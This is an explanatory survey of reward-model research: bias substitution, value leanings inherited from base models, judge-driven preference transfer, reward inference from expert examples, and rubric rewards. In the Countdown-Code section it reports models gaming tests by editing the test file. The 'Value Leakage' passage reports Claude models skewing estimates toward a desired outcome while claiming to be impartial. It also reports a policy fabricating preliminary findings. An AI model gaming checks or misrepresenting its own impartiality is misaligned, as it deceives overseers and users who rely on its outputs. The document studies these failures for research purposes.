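Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Once the policy can no longer earn reward through length, training pushes it towards other features that the reward model favours. Hedges already lower the reward and also add length, so a length penalty discourages them further. Accuracy may have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work things out. A developer who checked only length would have considered the repair a success.

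They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The proof constructs four starting policies for the same repaired reward model. The test results are identical for all four, but training improves one policy cleanly, improves another while worsening a second bias, and harms the other two. The effect of a repair depends on which answers the policy tends to write, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information.

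They recommend training policies on the reward before and after the repair, or at least using each version to select answers, and then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias repair they surveyed had done all of this. BiasReducer, which appeared later, comes closer. Liu and colleagues trained policies on one of their edited reward models and found less verbosity and sycophancy at similar quality, but those measures do not include confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

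## Does a reward model inherit values from the language model it is built on?

Developers build a reward model by adjusting a language model with Bradley–Terry training on people's comparisons. Those comparisons are few relative to the text the model has already learned from, and they leave many questions open. If no pair in the data sets an answer that praises independence against one that praises friendship, the raters never decide which should score higher. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that such scores depend partly on the *base model*, the language model the developer started from, which gives the reward model a preference for some values that did not come from the raters.

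### Scoring every one-word answer

The evidence relies on *exhaustive token search*, a method that Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma has about 256,000, which is few enough to score them all, so the search can't miss a high-scoring single-token answer.

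One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the base model explained about a quarter of the differences in how they ranked the tokens. But almost all of that quarter could also be explained by the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, where three of the four Gemma models ranked above every Llama model, so this comparison couldn't separate the effect of the base model from that of general quality.

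The 2026 study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the reward models scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". *Communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". On questions about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that a model scores one group of words higher whatever the question.

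The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, which means that the group averages lay about 0.4 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

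A second set of lists covered five moral themes. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so those results may reflect a preference for certain vocabulary more than a moral view.

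### The same split in the base models

The ten reward models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the split in the base models. They measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split, including the reversal on negative questions. The pretrained versions, which had no instruction tuning, showed it too, so the split can't come from instruction tuning alone.

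A second comparison treats the difference between two language models as a reward. The exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives the best policy for a known reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers score higher. If π_ref is Gemma and π* is Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, but the formula works for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability.

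In practice, the raw log-ratio gives large values to answers that neither model would ever write. Suppose a scrap of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. Its log-ratio is 6.9, higher than the 3.9 for a word that goes from 1% to 50%. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

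where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The word now scores about 1 and the scrap of code practically nothing. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure recovered all ten.

Of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" had the highest score in the comparison of the two small models. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, though the weighting could explain part of that growth if larger models put more of their probability on a single answer. These pairings used only one question, so they are narrower evidence than the results on 54 questions.

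### How much preference data it takes to offset the lean

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. On a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed as training raised the Gemma model's scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and remained until the end.

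They then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. That figure is uncertain because it seems to rest on one training run for each amount of data. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training all the weights might have changed the models more.

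Training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did. After 106,000 pairs of Skywork data, its gap with the others had not narrowed and had perhaps widened.

Two other reward models, built by a different group on Gemma and Llama, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a regulariser, a training term that preserves the model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too. The original contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from these two models, so it probably overstates the gap between a typical pair of reward models.

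Newer reward models can train on far more data. The Skywork-V2 dataset has 40 million pairs, about 400 times the threshold for Llama and Gemma, and all ten reward models in the survey predate it. Running the same search on the Qwen and Llama versions of Skywork-V2 would show whether the lean persists at that scale.

It is also unclear how well findings from one-word answers apply to the long answers that reward models normally score. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to find high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and saw similar patterns, but these answers are still much shorter than a page of advice.

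### Stereotypes, politics and language

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) looked for the base model's influence on more consequential values. It tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Models with higher benchmark scores were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but this relationship disappeared among models from the same base family. The family therefore predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did.

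Gender bias, by contrast, differed between two reward models built on Llama. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, an older Skywork model scored the male version higher than the female one 73% of the time, while ArmoRM did so close to 50% of the time. Much evidently depends on training after the base model, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the direction of this bias largely to individual training runs. The measurement is also sensitive to the prompt, since adding an explicit instruction lowered the Skywork figure to 61%.

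Preference data can also introduce its own value biases. In the first token search, some reward models ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among the worst possible answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from the data meant to make models harmless, where such words may appear mostly in rejected answers. They also found that many reward models scored common words higher than rare ones with similar emotional tone. This seems more likely to come from pretraining, which teaches a model how frequent words are, since raters have no obvious reason to prefer common words.

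The source of political leanings is less clear. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones. The lean was stronger in larger models, but those models also had different training data. The lean need not come from the base model, since feedback can also shift a model's politics. In an experiment reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), two copies of the same base model learned from the same questions and candidate answers, one with mostly Democratic feedback and the other with mostly Republican feedback. The copies moved apart politically in all three model families tested. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic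 groups, and that asking a model to adopt a particular group's point of view didn't solve this.

Reward models may inherit some of their handling of languages from the language models they are built on. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen scored answers most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while two models built on Llama and Gemma were biased towards English. The paper suggests that this pattern follows the languages in the pretraining data, but this is only a hypothesis, because the comparison covers three models that also differ in their preference data.

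### From the reward model to the policy

Christian and colleagues argue that the lean will affect trained language models because it changes which answers score highest, but they didn't train any policies to check.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why the reward model's family could matter. Suppose the reference policy answers "love" four times as often as "freedom", and a reward model from the same family scores "love" 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio by e², or about 7.4, so the policy then answers "love" about 30 times as often. If the reward model comes from another family and scores "freedom" 0.2 higher, the trained policy answers "freedom" almost twice as often as "love". Mixing families can therefore reverse a preference, but there is no reason to expect a balanced result. Developers also have a reason not to mix families, since Fein and colleagues cite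 earlier work in which RLHF gave better results when the policy and the reward model shared a base.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained policies and measured how each weighed honesty against kindness, for example when telling someone what a speaker thought of their bad cake. They tried every combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to affect the outcome more than the dataset or the method did. This shows that a policy keeps some of its own starting values, but because every run that used a reward model used the same one, the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model passes on the values of its base.

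A reward model may also inherit values from its language model's fine-tuning, not only from its pretraining. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the views that models expressed during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and during the preference training that followed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on one set of chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With another dataset, that share hardly changed, but the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

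Preference training then moved these views much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same views. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the policy's views considerably. This suggests that a modest number of comparisons chosen to test a particular value might also offset the leaning a reward model inherits better than 100,000 ordinary ones, but developers would need to know which values to test.

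### When the scores come from a judge model

An AI judge can pass a preference to a model trained on its scores, even when the text it scores is unrelated to that preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a favourite animal, either with an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning. A small policy wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and GRPO trained it on the judge's scores. Each experiment compared two policies whose judges had different favourites. In 17 of 46 experiments, the two policies' preferences diverged detectably towards their respective judges' favourites. The divergence was relative, since in most experiments both policies' preferences moved in the same direction but by different amounts. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed.

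The effects were small. In a typical successful experiment, the relative odds of the two animals' names differed by about 6% between the two policies. The policies' written answers changed in only two experiments. When judges favoured rude or harsh answers, some policies' choices about their own manner shifted by up to one percentage point.

Transfer also seems to require a close match between judge and policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, or when it was an 8-billion-parameter model from either family. Their judge scored the policy's text by the probability it gave that text. Most judges write out a grade instead, and they might transfer more or less of their preferences.

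Judges also have unintended biases, and asking them to be impartial may not remove these. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which a model's numerical estimate decides whether a good donation takes place. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good outcome to some degree. Claude models often kept adjusting their estimates until the donation went through, while claiming to be unbiased. The test involved estimates rather than grades, but it is a reason to distrust a judge's claim to be fair.

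A judge model's political lean doesn't necessarily push the policy in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models to place answers on a political scale, with positive scores for the left. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62 and a balanced one 15.5. A developer who used these judges to reward scores near zero would push the policy slightly to the right of the balanced answer. The three judges largely agreed, so averaging their scores wouldn't correct this. But the test included only one balanced answer, which may have leaned a little to the left.

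## Can a reward be inferred from examples of expert work?

Expert work such as poems, bug fixes and worked solutions is easy to collect but hard to grade, and archives rarely include scores or a worse version of each item for comparison. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward from the examples alone, by looking for one under which the expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible.

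Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's text is simpler than inferring a reward from it. But fine-tuning gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and if the examples contain only final answers, it doesn't teach the reasoning behind them. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on the products of four-digit numbers, and the model got 0.5% of new products right. With reinforcement learning, a model can develop its own reasoning if its results are scored.

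### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The basic difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If the reward is zero whatever the agent does, every behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. Several more sensible rewards can also fit equally well. For example, someone who always takes the same road to work may want to save time or may like the view. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring one under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

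The KL penalty used in language-model training removes some of this ambiguity. With the penalty, a zero reward leaves the policy identical to the reference policy, so it is consistent only with an expert who writes exactly like the reference. If we assume that the expert is the ideal policy for some reward, the earlier formula gives that reward as β times the log of the expert's probability divided by the reference policy's, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

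In practice, the examples still don't determine the reward. The formula requires the probability that the expert would give to every possible answer, and a dataset usually contains one answer per question. The ratio also reflects every difference between the expert and the reference policy, whether or not it matters. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the reference policy 60%, and the expert writes in short sentences 90% of the time and the reference policy 10%. If the two features are independent, being correct adds β · ln 6, or about 1.8β, to the recovered reward, and short sentences add β · ln 81, or about 4.4β. Short sentences add more than twice as much as being correct because they better distinguish the expert's answers from the reference policy's.

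### Experts make mistakes, and so do designers

Even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour wouldn't show which parts of it were mistakes. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure by which a person turns goals into actions, errors included. We observe only the behaviour, not the reward or planner behind it. A chess player who loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

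"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any other. One such pair combines a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person did. Inferring the real reward therefore requires an assumption about which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour alone can't justify that assumption. Methods that train a language model to match expert answers mostly assume that the experts made no mistakes, so they train the model to match a reference solution even when it is wrong.

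*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), applies similar reasoning to the people who write rewards. A designer usually chooses a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. The method therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. If the intended reward is r\*, it assumes that the designer writes the proxy r̃ with probability

P(r̃ | r\*) ∝ exp(b · V)

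where V is the average intended reward that an agent would earn by optimising r̃ in the training situations, and b measures how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Since there was no lava in training, the designer would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or loved it. The inferred probabilities therefore stay spread over many possible values for lava, and a cautious robot goes around it. Similarly, an answer check written for mathematics is good evidence that correctness matters there, but almost no evidence of how the model should talk to a grieving user. The method has to work out how agents would behave under many candidate rewards, which is feasible in a small grid world but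 takes a great deal of computation for a language model.

### A game between a policy and a critic

Most recent methods for language models infer the reward by training a second model, the *critic*, to distinguish expert answers from the policy's answers. The policy earns reward when the critic classifies its answers as expert.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive such a contest from the KL formula. They look for the reward whose ideal policy would make the expert's answers as probable as possible. The direction in which to change the reward r is

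(1/β) · (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

Each update to the reward function raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's own answers. Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the expert's, these two effects cancel on average and the reward stops changing.

In their method, RARO, one language model plays both roles:

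1. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons about it and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer. After reasoning about both, it picks the one it takes to be the expert's or calls a tie.
3. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
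4. A version of GRPO updates the model on both roles together.

With these numbers, the critic does best by calling a tie unless its confidence in one answer is above 55%. Without the tie option, it would have to pick randomly between two equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward random.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with final answers. For poetry, the experts were published poets, and the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. All figures are percentages.

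| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer check | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | Not possible |

RARO outperforms every other method that doesn't use a verifier. It achieves 94% of the improvement that a verifier brings on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. Countdown is a favourable case because a critic can check a short sum far more easily than find one.

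On DeepMath, the critic may not need to judge the mathematics. It is given both the expert's final answer and the policy's, so it could simply call a tie whenever they match, which would make it an answer check on a different scale. The actual critic settled at calling a tie about 70% of the time, but the 1.5B model finished with 41% accuracy, so many ties probably rewarded wrong answers.

The poetry result is more interesting because nobody could have written a check for the quality of a poem. But the policy's poems lost three comparisons out of four, and the judge, GPT-5, is a language model with its own biases. Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each question. On DeepMath, this raised the 7B model's accuracy from 58% to 68%. In poetry, the 7B model's win rate stayed at 25%, which suggests that the critic could do little more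 to improve the poems as judged by GPT-5.

### Why the contest is unstable

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath run to see what kept training stable. With its reasoning removed, the critic labeled every pair a tie, so the policy stopped learning. Judging single answers instead of pairs made the reward much noisier.

They also removed the store of old answers that normally supplies half of the critic's training data. The critic could then no longer detect the policy's earlier tricks, and the policy could return to them. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung wildly, and in the end it rated every comparison a tie. Each of these three changes lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Removing the tie option lowered it by 2.7 points, which could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

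Even the complete RARO method oscillated on poetry. It also learns more slowly than training with an answer check. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needed more steps on Countdown to reach a similar accuracy.

Reusing the critic after training also poses a problem. When a policy matches the expert perfectly, its answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, so the best possible critic gives every answer the same score. The better the training works, the less the final critic's scores need to reflect what makes an answer good. Cai and colleagues also report that the critic may give high scores to very different answers at different points in training, which makes it hard to say what reward the method has inferred.

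### Learning a reward for each token of reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method meant to learn a reward that stays useful after training. R-AIRL needs the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. Its critic estimates, for each token in a solution, the probability D that the token belongs to good reasoning.

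The critic's good examples are the expert's solutions, plus any of the policy's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. Its bad examples are the policy's other solutions, plus deliberately corrupted versions of the expert's solutions. To corrupt an arithmetic solution, a program changes a number, flips an operator or swaps the final answer with an earlier result. For the other subjects, a language model writes a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

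The reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D), which is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9. A *dense* reward scores every token, an *interval* reward every fifteenth, and a *sparse* reward only the last. In all three versions, the program averages the scores over the solution, and GRPO gives every token in the solution the same advantage. The dense reward therefore changes only how the program calculates the solution's overall score, and doesn't reinforce good steps while discouraging bad ones within the same solution.

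Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets: GSM8K, the medical questions of MedReason, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings. They counted the best of R-AIRL's three versions in each setting, which could have inflated the result, but the sparse version alone also beat supervised fine-tuning in seven.

The wins vary much more in size. On GSM8K, the sparse reward improved on fine-tuning by 14 to 16 points. The other four wins were by 2.5 points or less even with the best version, so they could be due to chance, given the uncertainty in each score. The policy was a Llama model in both losses.

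The choice between sparse and dense rewards can matter more than the choice between R-AIRL and fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, fine-tuning reached 70.1%, the sparse reward 85.8% and the dense reward only 38.4%. With Qwen3-4B, however, the dense reward reached 89.6%, almost the same as the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's instability to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising but accuracy didn't.

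Ordinary training with an answer check beat R-AIRL in all nine settings, by 1 to 5 points. R-AIRL is therefore useful mainly where no such check exists, and these datasets can't show how well it would do there.

### Choosing answers on other tasks

A reward that captures good reasoning in general should also work on subjects it wasn't trained on. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and used a learned reward to pick one. The rewards came from critics built on two other models, with each critic trained on one of the three datasets and tested on all three. In all 18 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset, the chosen solution was right more often than a random one, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

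Six of the 18 combinations used the same dataset for training and testing, which leaves 12 that test transfer between datasets. Four of those 12 are suspicious. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, the critics trained on medical questions produced the same gains, to the decimal, as the critics trained on the dataset being tested. This happened with both base models, so it looks like a copying error. The other eight gains range from 3.0 to 10.1 points and are good evidence of some transfer.

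The ability that transfers is choosing among solutions that a policy has already written. Training is harder because the policy changes its answers in response to the reward and can find ones that the critic misjudges. Random choice is also a weak baseline. In a related comparison, taking the most common answer became more competitive as the number of samples grew, and weighting those votes by the learned reward gave the best results overall.

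Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the token scores show where a solution goes wrong. They changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the dense reward. This drop was within seven tokens of the change in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance. But the critics had been trained on solutions corrupted in the same ways, so the test is weaker evidence that the scores can locate errors that models make naturally.

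### When the critic learns the expert's style

A critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's work, and quality is only one of the clues it can use. If the expert's answers are shorter or use different punctuation, the critic can recognise them without judging their content, and the policy then learns to imitate those habits. Preference-based reward models have a similar problem when they favour longer answers, but a critic can learn to reward an irrelevant feature that no rater prefers, as long as it is more common in the expert's work.

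In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to repair Python programs, using 22,000 fixes written by people. A policy rewarded only by the critic learned to make small edits, as the human programmers did, but didn't get better at fixing bugs. Edit size is visible in every example, but the critic would have to infer correctness. In an experiment on story writing, a critic that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down as the policy and critic reacted to each other.

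R-AIRL's rule about final answers is meant to prevent this. Because some of the policy's own solutions count as good, the critic can't judge a solution just by detecting whether the policy wrote it. When Fanconi and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K with a 3B model and an interval reward, it raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between a solution's reward and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the corrupted solutions raised that correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, though accuracy hardly changed.

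The rule works, but it is a hand-written answer check. When the expert's final answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, comparing it with the policy's answer is what a simple verifier does. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of external verifiers, and the policy does not receive the result of the comparison directly. But the rule added 25 points, which suggests that much of R-AIRL's success on GSM8K depends on it. The rule can't be applied to essays or poems, because they have no final answer to compare.

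Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, builds the check into the reward by multiplying the critic's score by a verifier's result, so an incorrect answer gets no reward however human it looks. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as people's. A model trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but often rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. A programmer reviewing the change would probably prefer the smaller edit, so here the expert's style is part of the quality that the tests don't measure.

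For stories, another model summarised each story's plot, style and tone, and the critic saw only the summary. This made training more stable, but somebody has to choose which features the summary includes, which the method was supposed to learn from examples.

The combination can also protect against a faulty verifier. Damani and colleagues used Countdown-Code, where the model can pass by editing the test file, and about 10% of their example solutions did this. When they fine-tuned a model on these examples and then trained it with the tests as the only reward, more than 96% of its answers were hacks, and a stronger KL penalty didn't prevent this. With VARL, the rate was 1%.

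The arithmetic of an ideal critic suggests why. It gives an answer the score

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy)

where the two terms are the probabilities of that answer under the expert and the policy. If cheating appears in 10% of the examples and 90% of the policy's answers, a typical cheating answer scores 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. A trick loses value as the policy overuses it. But the same formula gives cheating a score of 0.5 when the policy cheats as often as the examples do, so the critic has no objection to errors at the rate at which experts make them.

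### Larger critics and longer training

The problem of style imitation might go away if the critic keeps learning. Once the policy writes in the expert's style, the critic can no longer use style to tell the two apart and has to find a deeper difference. Bou and colleagues tested this idea with a method called RAL, which uses reference answers without any reasoning and allows the critic to be much larger than the policy. The critic sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. That probability is the policy's reward, as long as the answer's format is valid.

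They first used three tasks with checkable answers and kept the check for evaluation only. The third task is to work out a molecule's formula from a line of text describing its structure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Answer check | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
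| RAL, smaller critic | 86.1 (0.6B) | 71.8 (1.7B) | 77.3 (8B) |
| RAL, larger critic | 94.9 (4B) | 87.8 (32B) | 81.6 (32B) |

This is the best evidence so far that a reward inferred from examples can replace a verifier. On molecular formulas, RAL did better than the answer check. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because the check gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong, while the critic can still score some wrong answers higher than others. But plain fine-tuning did far better than either on that task. RAL also trained for longer than the runs with an answer check, so on the first two tasks it is safer to conclude that RAL matched the check than that it beat it.

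These tasks are also unusually easy for a critic. The product of two numbers has almost no style, so a policy can do little to imitate expert answers except be correct. Bou and colleagues therefore also tested RAL on scientific writing. In one experiment, they compared it with a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt described the real papers as medical and biomedical. The policy trained against the fixed judge wrote about microplastics and Pacific oysters in 125 of 128 abstracts. With RAL's evolving critic, the abstracts became almost entirely biomedical and remained varied.

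In the hardest test, the policy had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. Evaluators who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD were shown a real abstract and a generated one, and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 44% for the policy before training and 21% to 37% for three frontier models. When a panel of five language models judged the trained policy's abstracts, it chose wrongly 35% of the time.

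The imitation is impressive, but it also shows the method's limit. Real grant abstracts often describe preliminary findings, and Bou and colleagues note that the policy's later abstracts based their hypotheses on "purported preliminary findings". The policy had only a title, so it invented any findings it described. A critic given only the title and abstract can't distinguish a real result from a plausible fake. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both models, which would at least let the critic check the abstract against them.

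### Inferring a reward that people can read

A neural critic doesn't show which features it rewards, so *GRACE* infers the reward as Python code, for agents that navigate mazes, control simulated robots and use Android apps. A language model reads examples of expert and random behaviour and writes a set of reward functions. A search then scores each function by how well it separates expert situations from the rest. The language model receives the code of a promising function and the cases that function got wrong, and writes a corrected version. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the bad examples, much as the other methods keep updating their critics.

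The code can work well with very little data. On a maze task that involves opening two doors, GRACE's search used eight expert examples, and agents trained on the resulting reward succeeded every time. Agents trained with a neural critic and 2,000 examples succeeded 37% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the neural critic had to work from pictures of the maze, while the code had direct access to the type and colour of every object. On a simulated humanoid, where the input is a long list of numbers, a neural critic with 200 examples did better than the code.

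A reward function written as readable code can have the same bias as a neural critic, but people can see the bias. The function for a hopping robot rewards negative values of two state variables, with only the comment that "expert states are typically negative", which has nothing to do with hopping. Another function, for setting a timer on a phone, gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. A developer can read that line and decide whether it is what users want.

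The code also shows where the examples are ambiguous. For the two doors, the search often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. The expert always used the right order, and random behaviour presumably seldom opened both doors, so a reward could fit the examples without including the order. Adding an example of an agent opening the doors in the wrong order fixes the problem, but somebody first has to notice that such an example is missing.

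## Can a model write the grading criteria or grade its own answers?

Reward code like GRACE's can check only what a program can measure. No program can decide whether medical advice is sound, but a language model can write a rubric that lists what sound advice should contain, and a second model can check an answer against it. Some researchers use neither a rubric nor a second model, and compute the reward from the answers and probabilities of the model being trained. This takes few resources, but nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes.

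### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The writing model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

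Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights wⱼ by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria are, in short:

- The answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents (essential, 1.0).
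- It explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first (important, 0.7).
- It interprets the patient's base deficit, a measure of the acidity (optional, 0.3).

If these three were the whole rubric, an answer with the right dose and the explanation would score 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. An answer with only the right dose would score 0.5, and so would an answer that got the dose wrong but met the other two criteria. GRPO would give those two answers the same advantage. Partial credit helps the model learn from partly right answers, but here it also rewards a good explanation of a dangerous dose. The designer could prevent this with a gate that gives no reward unless the answer meets every essential criterion.

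Using a list of criteria also averages out some of the judge's mistakes. Dash and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on K equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the score is at most 1/(4K). With six criteria, the standard deviation is at most 0.20, compared with up to 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict. A judge's errors on the same answer are probably related, so the real benefit is smaller.

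### Rubrics written before training

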